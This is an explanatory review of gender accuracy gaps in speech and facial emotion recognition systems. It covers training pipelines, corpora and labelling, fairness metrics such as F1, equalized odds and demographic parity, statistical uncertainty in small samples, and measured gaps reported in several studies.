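# Gender accuracy gaps in speech and facial emotion recognition: the evidence and the proposed causes

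## How emotion and stress classifiers work

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion to a person based on a voice recording or an image of their face. It is part of affective computing, the study of how machines can detect and imitate human feeling. Speech emotion recognition takes a recorded utterance, usually a few seconds long, and produces a label such as "anger" or a score for a quality such as how positive the speaker sounds. Facial expression recognition does the same with an image or video of a face. A stress classifier predicts whether a person is under stress, and may use their voice, face, words or body signals such as heart rate.

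These systems often score differently on women and men. The gender gap is the score on female samples minus the score on male samples, so it is positive when the system does better on women. Researchers have measured gaps in both directions and proposed several causes. "Gender" in these studies nearly always means a male or female tag on a recording or an image, because almost no dataset records anything else.

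### From a clip to a label

*EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that runs many speech models through one procedure, which is typical of the field. It converts each clip to a single audio channel with 16,000 samples per second. An encoder, usually a large neural network, turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe successive slices of the clip. A much smaller network, the classifier or "head", pools the vectors over time and outputs one number for each emotion. If the system must give a single answer, it picks the emotion with the highest number. *EMO-SUPERB* allows several answers and counts an emotion as predicted when its share exceeds 1/C, where C is the number of emotions. With four emotions the threshold is 0.25, so a model that outputs 0.2 for neutral, 0.35 for anger, 0.35 for sadness and 0.1 for happiness predicts both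 anger and sadness.

Older systems gave the classifier hand-designed features, such as filter-bank energies, which measure how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Wu and colleagues used these as a baseline and compared them with encoders on macro-F1. The F1 score for anger is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of clips labeled angry that are angry) and recall (the share of angry clips that the model finds), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions. Filter banks reached 0.19 on average, and the best encoder reached 0.38.

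During training, a program compares the network's output for each clip with the label that people gave it, computes a penalty for the mismatch, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. Wu and colleagues make rare emotions count more in this penalty because corpora hold many neutral clips and few fearful ones. The procedure does not separate emotion from other patterns in the data, so if sad training clips come mostly from women, a network can lower its penalty by treating a female voice as evidence of sadness.

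A fair test uses people who were not in the training data. IEMOCAP, a widely used corpus (a labelled collection of recordings), features ten actors performing in five pairs. Wu and colleagues train on three pairs, use a fourth to choose the best version of the model, test on the fifth, and rotate until every pair has been tested. According to a review they cite, half of earlier IEMOCAP studies split the recordings at random. One actor's clips often contain the partner's voice, so a test speaker's voice could also appear in the training data, and studies with such leaks score about 4 percent higher. Each pair has one woman and one man, so the gender gap in a single round is a difference between two individuals.

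Facial emotion classifiers follow similar steps. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, cropped and aligned every face, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained seven networks to choose among seven expressions. On average, the networks correctly classified about 86 percent of happy faces and 29 percent of disgusted faces, which make up about 2 percent of the images.

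### Four kinds of model

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, or across a picture-like map of a sound's frequencies. Early layers respond to edges and small patches, later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each emotion. Hosseini and colleagues tested MobileNet, a small network for phones, as well as ResNet and Xception, which have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past that layer and make deep networks easier to train.

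Transformers cut the input into pieces, such as square patches of a photograph or short stretches of sound. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every piece as a weighted mix of all the pieces, with weights that depend on their content. A single layer can therefore relate the brow to the mouth, while a convolutional network may need several layers. The Vision Transformer (ViT) applies this method to images alone, and CLIP processes images and text jointly.

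For speech the commonest recent design is a frozen self-supervised encoder with a small trained head. "Self-supervised" means that the encoder first trains on speech without any labels, on a puzzle that the audio itself supplies:

- wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches of its internal representation of the sound and trains to tell the hidden content from decoys.
- HuBERT groups similar slices of sound into clusters and trains to predict the cluster of each hidden slice.
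- WavLM follows HuBERT but adds noise to the training audio.
- XLS-R extends wav2vec 2.0 to many languages and more data.

Researchers then freeze the encoder and train only the head on emotion labels, which needs far less computing power. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a head with three convolutional layers, an attention layer that pools over time, and two linear layers. They combined it with 15 encoders and one filter-bank baseline on six corpora, for a total of 96 models. Because every model has the same head design, a difference between two of them must come from the encoder or the emotion data. Some teams also fine-tune the encoder, which means letting its weights change during emotion training. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three encoders of about 310 million parameters each, and the best reached a macro-F1 of 0.30 on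 eight emotions in the main test set.

A speech language model takes an audio clip and a written instruction and answers in text. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 corpora. The prompt listed the allowed emotions, a program searched the reply for one of them, and replies without a usable label counted as wrong. On 11 corpora, Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 differed by more than 20 points between the best and worst of five prompts, so a score from such a model, or a gap between two scores, is specific to the prompt used. Without extra training, both models scored below conventional classifiers on all 30 corpora that allowed a comparison, though both are small by 2026 standards, with about 7 billion parameters. Audio Flamingo 3's training data include IEMOCAP, so that corpus is not a valid held-out test for it.

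### Where the labels come from

In most naturalistic corpora, several annotators listen to each clip and each picks one emotion from a list. Under the plurality rule, the most frequent choice becomes the label. If five people vote neutral, anger, anger, sadness and sadness, the clip gets no label because anger and sadness tie. Busso and colleagues put 48,180 of the 267,905 clips in MSP-Podcast, about 18 percent, into a "no agreement" class for this reason. The alternative is to keep the votes as a distribution, in this example 0.2 neutral, 0.4 anger and 0.4 sadness, and train the model to reproduce it.

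In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) mixed the two approaches by training on distributions but keeping only clips in which one emotion received more than half of the votes. Filters like this remove the clips that listeners found hardest, so two studies of the same corpus may measure a gender gap on quite different clips.

Annotators may also rate a clip on scales from 1 to 7 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). The label is then the average rating. Agreement is modest in either case. Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41 for the eight emotion categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They publish every vote with the annotator's age and gender, so others can check whether annotators judge men and women differently.

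The label in an acted corpus is often the emotion the actor set out to portray, so no listeners are needed. In 24 of the 28 acted corpora that Zhang and colleagues collected, this intended emotion is the only label. All seven of their naturalistic corpora, which use material found in the world, are labelled with listeners' judgements instead. An advantage of scripted acting is that actors can say the same sentence in every emotion, so only the voice differs. But Busso and colleagues point out that actors tend to give exaggerated or stereotyped displays.

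Naturalistic speech is mostly neutral, so researchers who collect it try to increase the share of emotional clips. Busso and colleagues used existing emotion models to pick out promising podcast clips for annotation. In a test set they assembled without this step, about 46 percent of clips were neutral, compared with less than 30 percent in the whole corpus.

Stress labels can come from the situation in which a recording was made. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes the MuSE corpus, which holds recordings of 28 University of Michigan students, made once during final exams and once after them. A clip counts as stressed if it was recorded during the exam period, regardless of how the student felt that day. Any score for women is based on nine people, since the other 19 students were men.

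### The corpora that recur

Five speech corpora recur in work on gender gaps. The MSP-Podcast figures below come from Busso and colleagues, and the rest from Wu and colleagues.

| Corpus | Material | Size | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | English; actors in pairs, scripted and improvised | 10,039 clips, 12 hours | 5 women, 5 men |
| MSP-IMPROV | English; actors in pairs, scripted and improvised | 8,438 clips, 9.5 hours | 6 women, 6 men |
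| CREMA-D | English; actors speak 12 fixed sentences in six emotions | 7,442 clips, 5 hours | 43 women, 48 men |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | English; podcasts | 267,905 clips, 409 hours | 3,641 identified, others unknown |
| BIIC-Podcast | Taiwanese Mandarin; podcasts | 70,000 clips, 147 hours | unknown |

MSP-Podcast grew over ten years, and studies use whichever release was current. Version 1.10 had 166 hours of speech and version 1.12 had 324, so results from different releases are not based on the same data. BIIC-Podcast follows the same annotation protocol, and *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) uses the two datasets to compare languages. CREMA-D has separate labels for voice alone, face alone and both together. Wu and colleagues use the voice-only labels and note that many earlier speech studies trained on labels from people who had also seen the actor's face.

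The usual face datasets contain photographs taken under everyday conditions. AffectNet is the largest, with nearly a million images, about half of them labelled by hand. ExpW has over 90,000 images, FER2013 about 36,000 in greyscale, and RAF-DB around 30,000. All four cover happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and a neutral face. AffectNet adds contempt, and RAF-DB adds 12 blends such as "happily surprised".

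### How a sample gets its male or female tag

In acted corpora, the team that hires the actors records their sex, and every clip gets that label. Podcasts come with no such record, so Busso and colleagues first ran an automatic classifier that outputs only "Female" or "Male" to choose a balanced set of clips. Researchers then identified most speakers by hand, using the podcast's web page and listening to the recordings. The text of their paper gives 2,043 women and 1,598 men, but its table reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, because Wu and colleagues counted 904 women and 1,268 men in an earlier release. Clips can be balanced by gender even when speakers are not. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) drew 24,552 female and 24,466 male clips from version 1.10.

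Hosseini and colleagues used DeepFace, a face-analysis program that outputs "Woman" or "Man", to label gender in all their photographs. They argue that its mistakes do not undermine their comparisons because the same program processed every dataset. This holds only if the mistakes are equally common across expressions. If DeepFace mislabelled smiling men as women more often than unsmiling men, it would create a false link between women and happiness.

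A two-valued tag also cannot mark a speaker as transgender or non-binary, and an automatic tagger will sort such a speaker into one of the two groups by sound or appearance. Researchers who want to study these voices have to collect them separately. *TMASC* (Wong, 2026) presents a corpus of 196 transmasculine people, including 66 of their recordings, for research on vocal health and on how listeners perceive their speech.

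### Uses and legal status

Zhang and colleagues list call-centre monitoring and spoken dialogue systems among the uses of speech emotion recognition, and Hosseini and colleagues list surveillance and mental-health monitoring for facial emotion recognition. Lin and colleagues warn in *EMO-Debias* that errors on men's voices could delay mental-health care. The European Commission lists emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the practices prohibited by the European Union's AI Act. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, so their providers must assess risks, keep logs and use data good enough to minimise discriminatory outcomes. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay because the supporting technical standards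 were not ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates final approval of the delay to 29 June 2026. The amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, to 2 December 2027.

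## What counts as an accuracy gap between men and women

The size of a gender gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the score that researchers compute for each sex.

Most scores start from four counts. Take one emotion, such as sadness, and the clips of one sex. True positives (TP) are sad clips that the model labels sad, and false negatives (FN) are sad clips that it does not. False positives (FP) are other clips that the model wrongly labels sad, and true negatives (TN) are other clips that it correctly does not. Four ratios follow:

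- Recall, or the true positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of other clips that the model wrongly labels sad.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

### From one emotion to a whole corpus

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues compute a gap for each emotion e as d(e) = F1(female) − F1(male). A single figure for a whole corpus is harder to choose. The obvious candidate is the difference in macro-F1, but gaps in opposite directions cancel, as in this invented example:

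| Emotion | F1, women | F1, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Sadness | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Opposite gaps on individual emotions can largely cancel out in an overall score. In *Emo-bias*, models trained on BIIC-Podcast had an F1 about 0.25 higher for men on neutral speech and about 0.29 higher for women on happy speech, but the macro-F1 gap for one of them, XLS-R, was only 0.029.

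Lin and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute gap, which drops the minus signs before averaging and is 0.15 in the table above. In *EMO-Debias*, they instead use the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. This gives large gaps more weight. A model with a gap of 0.60 on one emotion and none on the other three also has a mean absolute gap of 0.15, but its root mean square is 0.30, against 0.16 for the model in the table. The paper summarises recall gaps and false-positive gaps in the same way.

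Neither summary shows whether accuracy is lower for women or for men. A model that is 15 points less accurate for women on every emotion gets the same figure as one that is 15 points less accurate for men, so a reader also needs the signed gap for each emotion.

Another common score is unweighted average recall, the mean recall across all emotions. It has been the field's standard metric since the 2009 INTERSPEECH Emotion Challenge, according to *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025). Outside emotion research, it is usually called balanced accuracy. With four emotions, a model that gives every clip the same label scores 0.25, because its recall is 1 for that emotion and 0 for the rest.

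Unweighted average recall can also hide opposite gaps, because averaging can cancel them. It doesn't show which emotions a model confuses, because it falls by the same amount whether the model mistakes men's neutral clips for happy or angry ones, a difference that would matter to a call centre. It also gives every emotion equal weight, however few clips there are of it. In one of the CREMA-D test sets in *EMO-Debias*, only seven clips are of sad men, so one more correct answer among them raises men's recall for sadness by 14 points and their average over six emotions by more than 2.

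### How F1 depends on how common an emotion is

A model can have the same error rates for women and men and still have a large F1 gap. Suppose a model's recall for sadness is 0.7 and its false positive rate is 0.1 for both sexes. The test set has 1,000 clips of each sex, but 500 of the women's clips are sad and only 100 of the men's. The F1 score for sadness is then about 0.78 for women and 0.54 for men.

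Among the women's clips, the model finds 350 of the 500 sad ones and wrongly labels 50 of the other 500 as sad. F1 is 700 / (700 + 50 + 150), or 0.78. Among the men's clips, it finds 70 of the 100 sad ones and wrongly labels 90 of the other 900 as sad. F1 is 140 / (140 + 90 + 30), or 0.54.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
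| Unweighted average recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.44 | +0.44 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | +0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Share of clips labelled sad | 0.40 | 0.16 | +0.24 |

The 24-point gap in F1 comes entirely from the mix of clips in the test set. Men have fewer sad clips and more that are not sad, so the same false positive rate produces more false alarms relative to correct detections, which lowers their F1. Accuracy, the share of all clips that the model gets right, is 8 points higher for men because the model does better on clips that are not sad and men have more of those.

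F1 = 2rp / (rp + f(1 − p) + p), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is prevalence (the share of clips that carry the emotion). *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) lowered prevalence from one half to one in a thousand while holding recall at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.1. F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850.

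Macro-F1 averages over emotions, but each F1 in that average still depends on prevalence, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds that macro-averaged precision also depends on prevalence, but macro-averaged recall does not.

The F1 gap caused by differences in how common an emotion is among women's and men's clips depends on the emotion. The MSP-Podcast test set in *EMO-Debias* has 17,748 clips of women and 16,125 of men. Happiness is the main emotion in 33 percent of the women's clips and 29 percent of the men's, and contempt in 2.1 percent of the women's and 1.1 percent of the men's. A model with recall 0.7 and false positive rate 0.1 for both sexes would have an F1 gap of about 2 points on happiness and about 8 on contempt. Researchers can remove this part of a gap by calculating F1 from each sex's recall and false positive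 rate with the same prevalence for both, but only if a study publishes those rates.

Even the false positive rate can change with the mix of emotions. Suppose a model labels 20 percent of neutral clips and 2 percent of angry clips as sad, for both men and women. If the women's clips that aren't sad are half neutral and half angry, the women's false positive rate for sadness is 11 percent. If the men's are nine-tenths neutral and one-tenth angry, the men's rate is about 18 percent.

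A change in class mix does not by itself affect recall, but Baygin and colleagues caution that in real data other things usually change with it. If one sex's sad clips are fainter or noisier than the other's, a recall gap will partly measure how hard the clips are.

### Fairness criteria

Some studies test whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion. The most common criteria in this field come from research on decisions such as lending. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two of them, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

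A model satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of the protected attribute, here the male or female tag, once the true label is fixed. For sadness this means two equations:

- P(model says sad | woman, sad) = P(model says sad | man, sad)
- P(model says sad | woman, not sad) = P(model says sad | man, not sad)

Equalized odds requires both the recall gap and the false-positive gap to be zero. The model in the worked example meets this requirement exactly, despite its 24-point gap in F1.

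Equal opportunity keeps only the first equation. Hardt and colleagues meant it for cases with an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. Emotions have no obvious counterpart, so *Responsible AI* (Domnich and Anbarjafari, 2021), a study of facial expression models, requires equal recall in general. The criterion leaves out false alarms. A model that found 80 percent of angry clips for both sexes would satisfy it even if it wrongly labeled 30 percent of men's calm clips angry, against 5 percent of women's.

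Demographic parity requires that P(model predicts happy | woman) = P(model predicts happy | man). This definition does not include the true label, so a perfect model can fail it. In the *EMO-Debias* test set, a model that made no mistakes would label 332 of every 1,000 women's clips happy and 286 of every 1,000 men's. To reach parity, it would have to get at least 46 of those 2,000 clips wrong. Hardt and colleagues add that a model can reach parity by being accurate for one group and guessing for the other, as long as it assigns the label to both groups at the same rate.

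Studies measure demographic parity in different ways. Domnich and Anbarjafari give the formula above but then measure demographic parity as the difference in accuracy. In the worked example, the accuracy gap is 8 points in favour of men, while the model labels women's clips sad 24 points more often than men's. The parity gap in *EMO-Debias* compares the rate for each sex with the rate for both sexes together, then adds up the squared differences over emotions without averaging them, so its scale changes with the number of emotions.

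A change to a model can narrow the gap on one criterion and widen it on another. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues tried adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second network can tell the speaker's sex from the model's internal representation. On MSP-Podcast with the WavLM encoder, this cut the parity gap from 0.12 to 0.03 but raised the recall gap from 0.19 to 0.52.

Equalized odds also has a weakness when a label applies more often to one sex than the other. A perfect model always satisfies it, but the best achievable model may not. Suppose 60 percent of sad clips sound clearly sad, 80 percent of other clips sound clearly not sad, and the rest of each group are ambiguous. These shares are the same for both sexes, but half of the women's clips are sad, compared with a tenth of the men's.

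Two-thirds of the women's ambiguous clips are then sad, so accuracy is highest if the model labels them all sad. Its recall for women is then 1.0 and its false positive rate is 0.2. Only 18 percent of the men's ambiguous clips are sad, so the model should label none of them sad, which gives a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0. The most accurate policy therefore has a recall gap of 40 points. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that, in general, if a label's prevalence differs between groups, fitting a good model for each group violates both equalized odds and demographic parity. This doesn't settle whether the policy is fair to a sad man with an ambiguous voice, who gets a wrong answer because other men are seldom sad.

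All three criteria depend only on the gender tags, the labels and the predictions, so Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious". A model that copies the annotators' labels can therefore satisfy equalized odds perfectly, even if the annotators hear anger more readily in men.

### Differences that arise by chance

A measured gap is an estimate from a limited number of clips. Domnich and Anbarjafari tested their models on five women and five men with 12 videos each, or 60 videos per sex. For two independent groups, the usual 95 percent interval around a difference in accuracy is

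±1.96 × √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of clips. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) uses an interval of this type for gaps between groups, and notes that better methods exist for small samples.

With 60 clips per sex and accuracy near 70 percent, the interval around the gap is about ±16 points. A measured gap of 10 points in favour of women is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 6 points in favour of men to 26 in favour of women. The test set has only 10 videos per sex for each of its six original emotions, so the same formula gives about ±40 points for a single emotion.

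The true intervals are wider still, because the formula assumes independent clips. Twelve videos of one person show the same face and way of smiling, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on others. If correctness has a correlation of 0.1 between clips of the same person, the ±16 points become about ±24.

Baygin and colleagues built an artificial example with 700 recordings from ten people and an overall accuracy of 0.857. The confidence interval ran from 0.829 to 0.881 when they treated the recordings as independent, and from 0.677 to 0.916 when they resampled whole people. More recordings of the same ten people would do little to narrow the wider interval.

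Differences between speakers are large in real data as well. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues scored their models separately on each speaker and summarised the spread with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every speaker has the same score and approaches 1 when all but one speaker score zero. On MSP-Podcast the average was 0.329. With only a few speakers of each sex, one or two people whose emotions are hard to recognise can create a gender gap.

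Large corpora reduce the uncertainty in overall accuracy gaps. On the 33,873 clips of the *EMO-Debias* test set, the interval around the gap is about ±1 point if the clips are independent. The interval is still about ±8 points for the gap in recall on contempt, because only 369 clips from women and 185 from men have that label.

Testing many emotions makes false positives more likely. If a model has no gap on any of eight emotions and the tests are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one emotion will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5 percent level. Averaging absolute gaps also overstates differences, because random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. With 60 clips per sex and accuracy near 70 percent, a model with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of almost 7 percentage points.

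*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the common practice in fairness audits of counting any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 20 points, as unfair, whether a group has 10 members or 10,000. It proposes a statistical test whose threshold depends on group size.

Some groups are too small for any test to show a significant disadvantage. If a model gives a positive answer to only 10 percent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before getting no positive answers at all counts as significant evidence of disadvantage. Samples of rare emotions often fall below such limits. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which ordinary sampling variation reversed conclusions about fairness.

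These intervals cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test clips, and training adds more. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate, the unweighted average recall of a large HuBERT model on MSP-Podcast rose from 0.570 to 0.624. A gap measured on one trained network may therefore not appear in another with the same design and data.

### Small gaps in weak models

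Weak models tend to have small gaps because they recognise little in anyone's clips. Hardt and colleagues note that a model that gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalized odds. Of the 43 audio models that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues first trained on MSP-Podcast, 10 scored exactly 0.250 on four emotions, the score for giving every clip the same label. Such a model has a recall of 1 on one emotion and 0 on the others for both women and men, so its recall gaps are all zero. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues left out models at or near chance when they compared speakers.

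A small gap can reflect low accuracy for both sexes. In *Emo-bias*, the filter-bank baseline had a mean absolute F1 gap of 2.7 points over six corpora, compared with about 5 to 6 points for the 15 pre-trained encoders. Its gap on CREMA-D was only 0.6 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's low accuracy and recall. Relative to the macro-F1 scores in *EMO-SUPERB*, the gaps are similar, at 14 percent of the filter banks' 0.19 and 13 to 16 percent of the best encoder's 0.38. Lin and colleagues also report a gap of exactly zero for disgust on BIIC-Podcast for many models, most likely because the models detected almost no disgust in either sex.

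The speech language model Ultravox is a clearer case, because its gap grew as its score improved. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, tested it on MELD-ST, a set of dialogue recordings in English, Japanese and German. They averaged the absolute gaps in recall, false positive rate, accuracy and weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores in proportion to how common each emotion is. With speech alone, Ultravox had the lowest weighted F1 of the six models, 27.4 percent, and the smallest average gap, 1.9 points. Adding a transcript raised its weighted F1 to 32.5 percent and its average gap to 4.9 points. The recall gap rose from 2.8 to 7.8 points.

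A model with a low score can still have a large gap. Qwen2-Audio reached only 34.9 percent on speech alone, yet its average gap of 5.5 points was one of the largest in the comparison. On MSP-Podcast, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that models with higher overall scores tended to have lower Gini coefficients, meaning that their performance was more even across speakers. The Gini coefficient divides the differences between speakers by the average score, so a model does not get a low value merely by doing badly for everyone. Gaps in points are not adjusted in this way, so they are hard to interpret without the separate scores for women and men.

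## Gaps measured in speech emotion models

In *Emo-bias*, the largest measurement of gender gaps in speech emotion recognition, Lin and colleagues trained 96 models and scored each one separately on women and men. The models scored slightly higher on women on average. Gaps on single emotions were much wider, some favoring women and others men, and depended more on the corpus than on the encoder. Other studies, using different models and metrics, found higher scores for men or almost no gap.

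### Fifteen encoders on six corpora

The 15 encoders included wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, XLS-R and several trained to reconstruct parts of the audio. The six corpora were IEMOCAP, MSP-IMPROV, CREMA-D, MSP-Podcast, BIIC-Podcast and BIIC-NNIME, a Mandarin corpus of actors' performances.

Macro-F1 was on average 2.5 points higher for women than for men on CREMA-D and 1.7 points higher on IEMOCAP. On MSP-Podcast, the gap depended on the encoder and ranged from 1.1 points in favour of women with XLS-R to 1.2 points in favour of men with DeCoAR 2.

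The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, was several times larger. The table shows its average over the 15 encoders, the encoders with the smallest and largest gaps, and two emotions, one on which women clearly led and one on which men did. All figures are in F1 points.

| Corpus | Mean absolute gap | Lowest to highest encoder | Women ahead on | Men ahead on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast | 9.7 | 8.4 to 11.3 | happiness, by 29 | neutral, by 25 |
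| CREMA-D | 5.2 | 3.5 to 6.8 | happiness, by 9 | disgust, by 4 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 5.1 | 4.3 to 6.8 | sadness, by 9 | neutral, by 5 to 6 |
| BIIC-NNIME | 4.7 | 3.4 to 6.3 | surprise, by 10 | anger, by 7 |
| MSP-Podcast | 4.2 | 2.9 to 4.7 | anger, by 9 | contempt, by 7 |
| IEMOCAP | 3.4 | 2.7 to 4.2 | happiness, by 7 | neutral, by 4 to 5 |

The gap varied more by corpus than by encoder. Every encoder had a larger gap on BIIC-Podcast than any encoder had on the other five corpora. Averaged over all six, the gap ranged from 4.9 points for wav2vec 2.0 and two other encoders to 6.3 points for Modified CPC, an early encoder trained to predict upcoming sound.

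Within a corpus, the sex with the higher score on a given emotion was the same with almost every encoder. On IEMOCAP, nine leading encoders all scored higher on happiness for women, by 6 to 10 points, and on neutral speech for men, by 2.5 to 7 points. On MSP-IMPROV, scores for sadness were 7 to 10 points higher for women across encoders. The gap for contempt on MSP-Podcast varied more, with men scoring 0.6 points higher with WavLM and 11.9 points higher with the VQ-APC encoder. Contempt is rare in that corpus, so a few clips can change its score a lot.

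The gaps varied between corpora. Models recognized anger better in women's speech in MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP, but better in men's speech in BIIC-NNIME. They recognized neutral speech better in men in five of the six corpora, but the gap was about 3 points on MSP-Podcast and 25 on BIIC-Podcast, even though these two corpora use the same eight emotions and the same annotation protocol.

The encoders agree, so these gaps are unlikely to come from chance in one training run. This agreement is weaker evidence about women and men in general, because Lin and colleagues scored every encoder on the same test speakers. If the women in a test set happen to express happiness unusually clearly, all 15 encoders will show a gap.

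An F1 gap can also arise partly because an emotion is more common in one sex's test clips than in the other's. This could account for many of the smaller gaps in the table, but probably not for the 29-point gap on happiness. A model with a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both sexes would show a gap that large only if the shares of happy clips were very different, for example 50 percent for women and 8 percent for men.

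Lin and colleagues also checked whether models do better on positive emotions in women and negative emotions in men. They added the gaps on positive emotions and subtracted the gaps on negative ones. For WavLM on MSP-IMPROV, women led by 2.6 points on happiness, 1.7 on anger and 8.4 on sadness, which gives 2.6 − 1.7 − 8.4 = −7.5. Results were positive on the two Mandarin corpora and mixed on the English ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that models trained on the Mandarin corpora associate women's speech with positive emotion and men's with negative emotion.

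On BIIC-Podcast, the gap on happiness accounts for most of that result. Models also did better on women for sadness, by 2 to 13 points, and the average gap on anger was under one point. The measure also depends on which emotions a dataset includes. MSP-IMPROV has one positive and two negative emotions, so a model that did 5 points better on women for all three would score −5, as if it favoured women mainly on negative emotions.

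Lin and colleagues linked the gaps mainly to differences between the emotions in women's and men's training clips and found little connection to the encoders' internal representations.

### A study in which men scored higher

In *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers* (2025), Mitra, Romana and colleagues at Apple found lower scores for women. They trained a small network on top of frozen encoders, using version 1.11 of MSP-Podcast. They tested it on that corpus's test set (244 speakers) and on five hours of in-house conversation from about 85 speakers.

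They computed each speaker's unweighted average recall over six emotions, then reported the percentage of speakers who scored above a threshold of 50 or 75 percent. The figures below are for the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

| Test set | Threshold | Women above it | Men above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 50% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| MSP-Podcast | 75% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
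| In-house | 50% | 28.6% | 44.8% |
| In-house | 75% | 7.1% | 13.8% |

A 16-point difference in this metric can result from a much smaller shortfall in women's recall, because many speakers score close to 50 percent and a small shift in recall moves many of them across that threshold. If speakers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 50-percent figures correspond to an average recall gap of about 2 points on MSP-Podcast and 6 or 7 points on the in-house set.

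The samples are also small. The in-house percentages match 8 of 28 women and 26 of 58 men, which gives a 95 percent interval of about ±21 points around the 16-point difference. On MSP-Podcast, the interval is about ±13 points around a 4.6-point difference, even if all 244 speakers were included and half were women. All four comparisons favour men, but the comparisons at the two thresholds use the same speakers, so the four results are not independent.

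The MSP-Podcast figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's overall result for the same model, in which 39.1 percent of speakers exceeded the 50 percent threshold. The overall share should lie between the women's 45.8 percent and the men's 50.4 percent. It could be lower if the total included speakers without a gender tag who exceeded the threshold much less often, but the paper does not explain the difference.

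Mitra and colleagues suggest that the male-skewed training set contributed to the gap. Their way of counting may also explain part of the contrast with *Emo-bias*. *Emo-bias* pooled all the clips of each sex, so a woman with hundreds of clips counts far more than a woman with 40. Mitra and colleagues gave each person equal weight. A model can therefore do well on women's clips as a whole while more women than men fall below the threshold.

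### The gap between the sexes and the spread among speakers

In *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, Wagner and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of difference on the same models. They compared seven pre-trained transformers from the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT families with CNN14, a convolutional network without pre-training. They trained all eight on MSP-Podcast to predict ratings of arousal, dominance and valence.

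The usual score for predicted ratings is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the human ratings, σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations, and μₓ and μᵧ are their means. The CCC is 1 if every prediction equals the human rating and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The last term lowers the score of a model whose predictions rise and fall with the ratings but are always too high or too low.

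Wagner and colleagues subtracted the men's CCC from the women's. For arousal and dominance, nearly all the models scored slightly lower for women on MSP-Podcast and slightly higher for women on IEMOCAP. For valence, all seven transformers scored higher for women, by 0.017 to 0.083 on MSP-Podcast and by 0.014 to 0.032 on IEMOCAP. CNN14 scored 0.080 higher for men on valence in MSP-Podcast, though its overall CCC was only 0.248.

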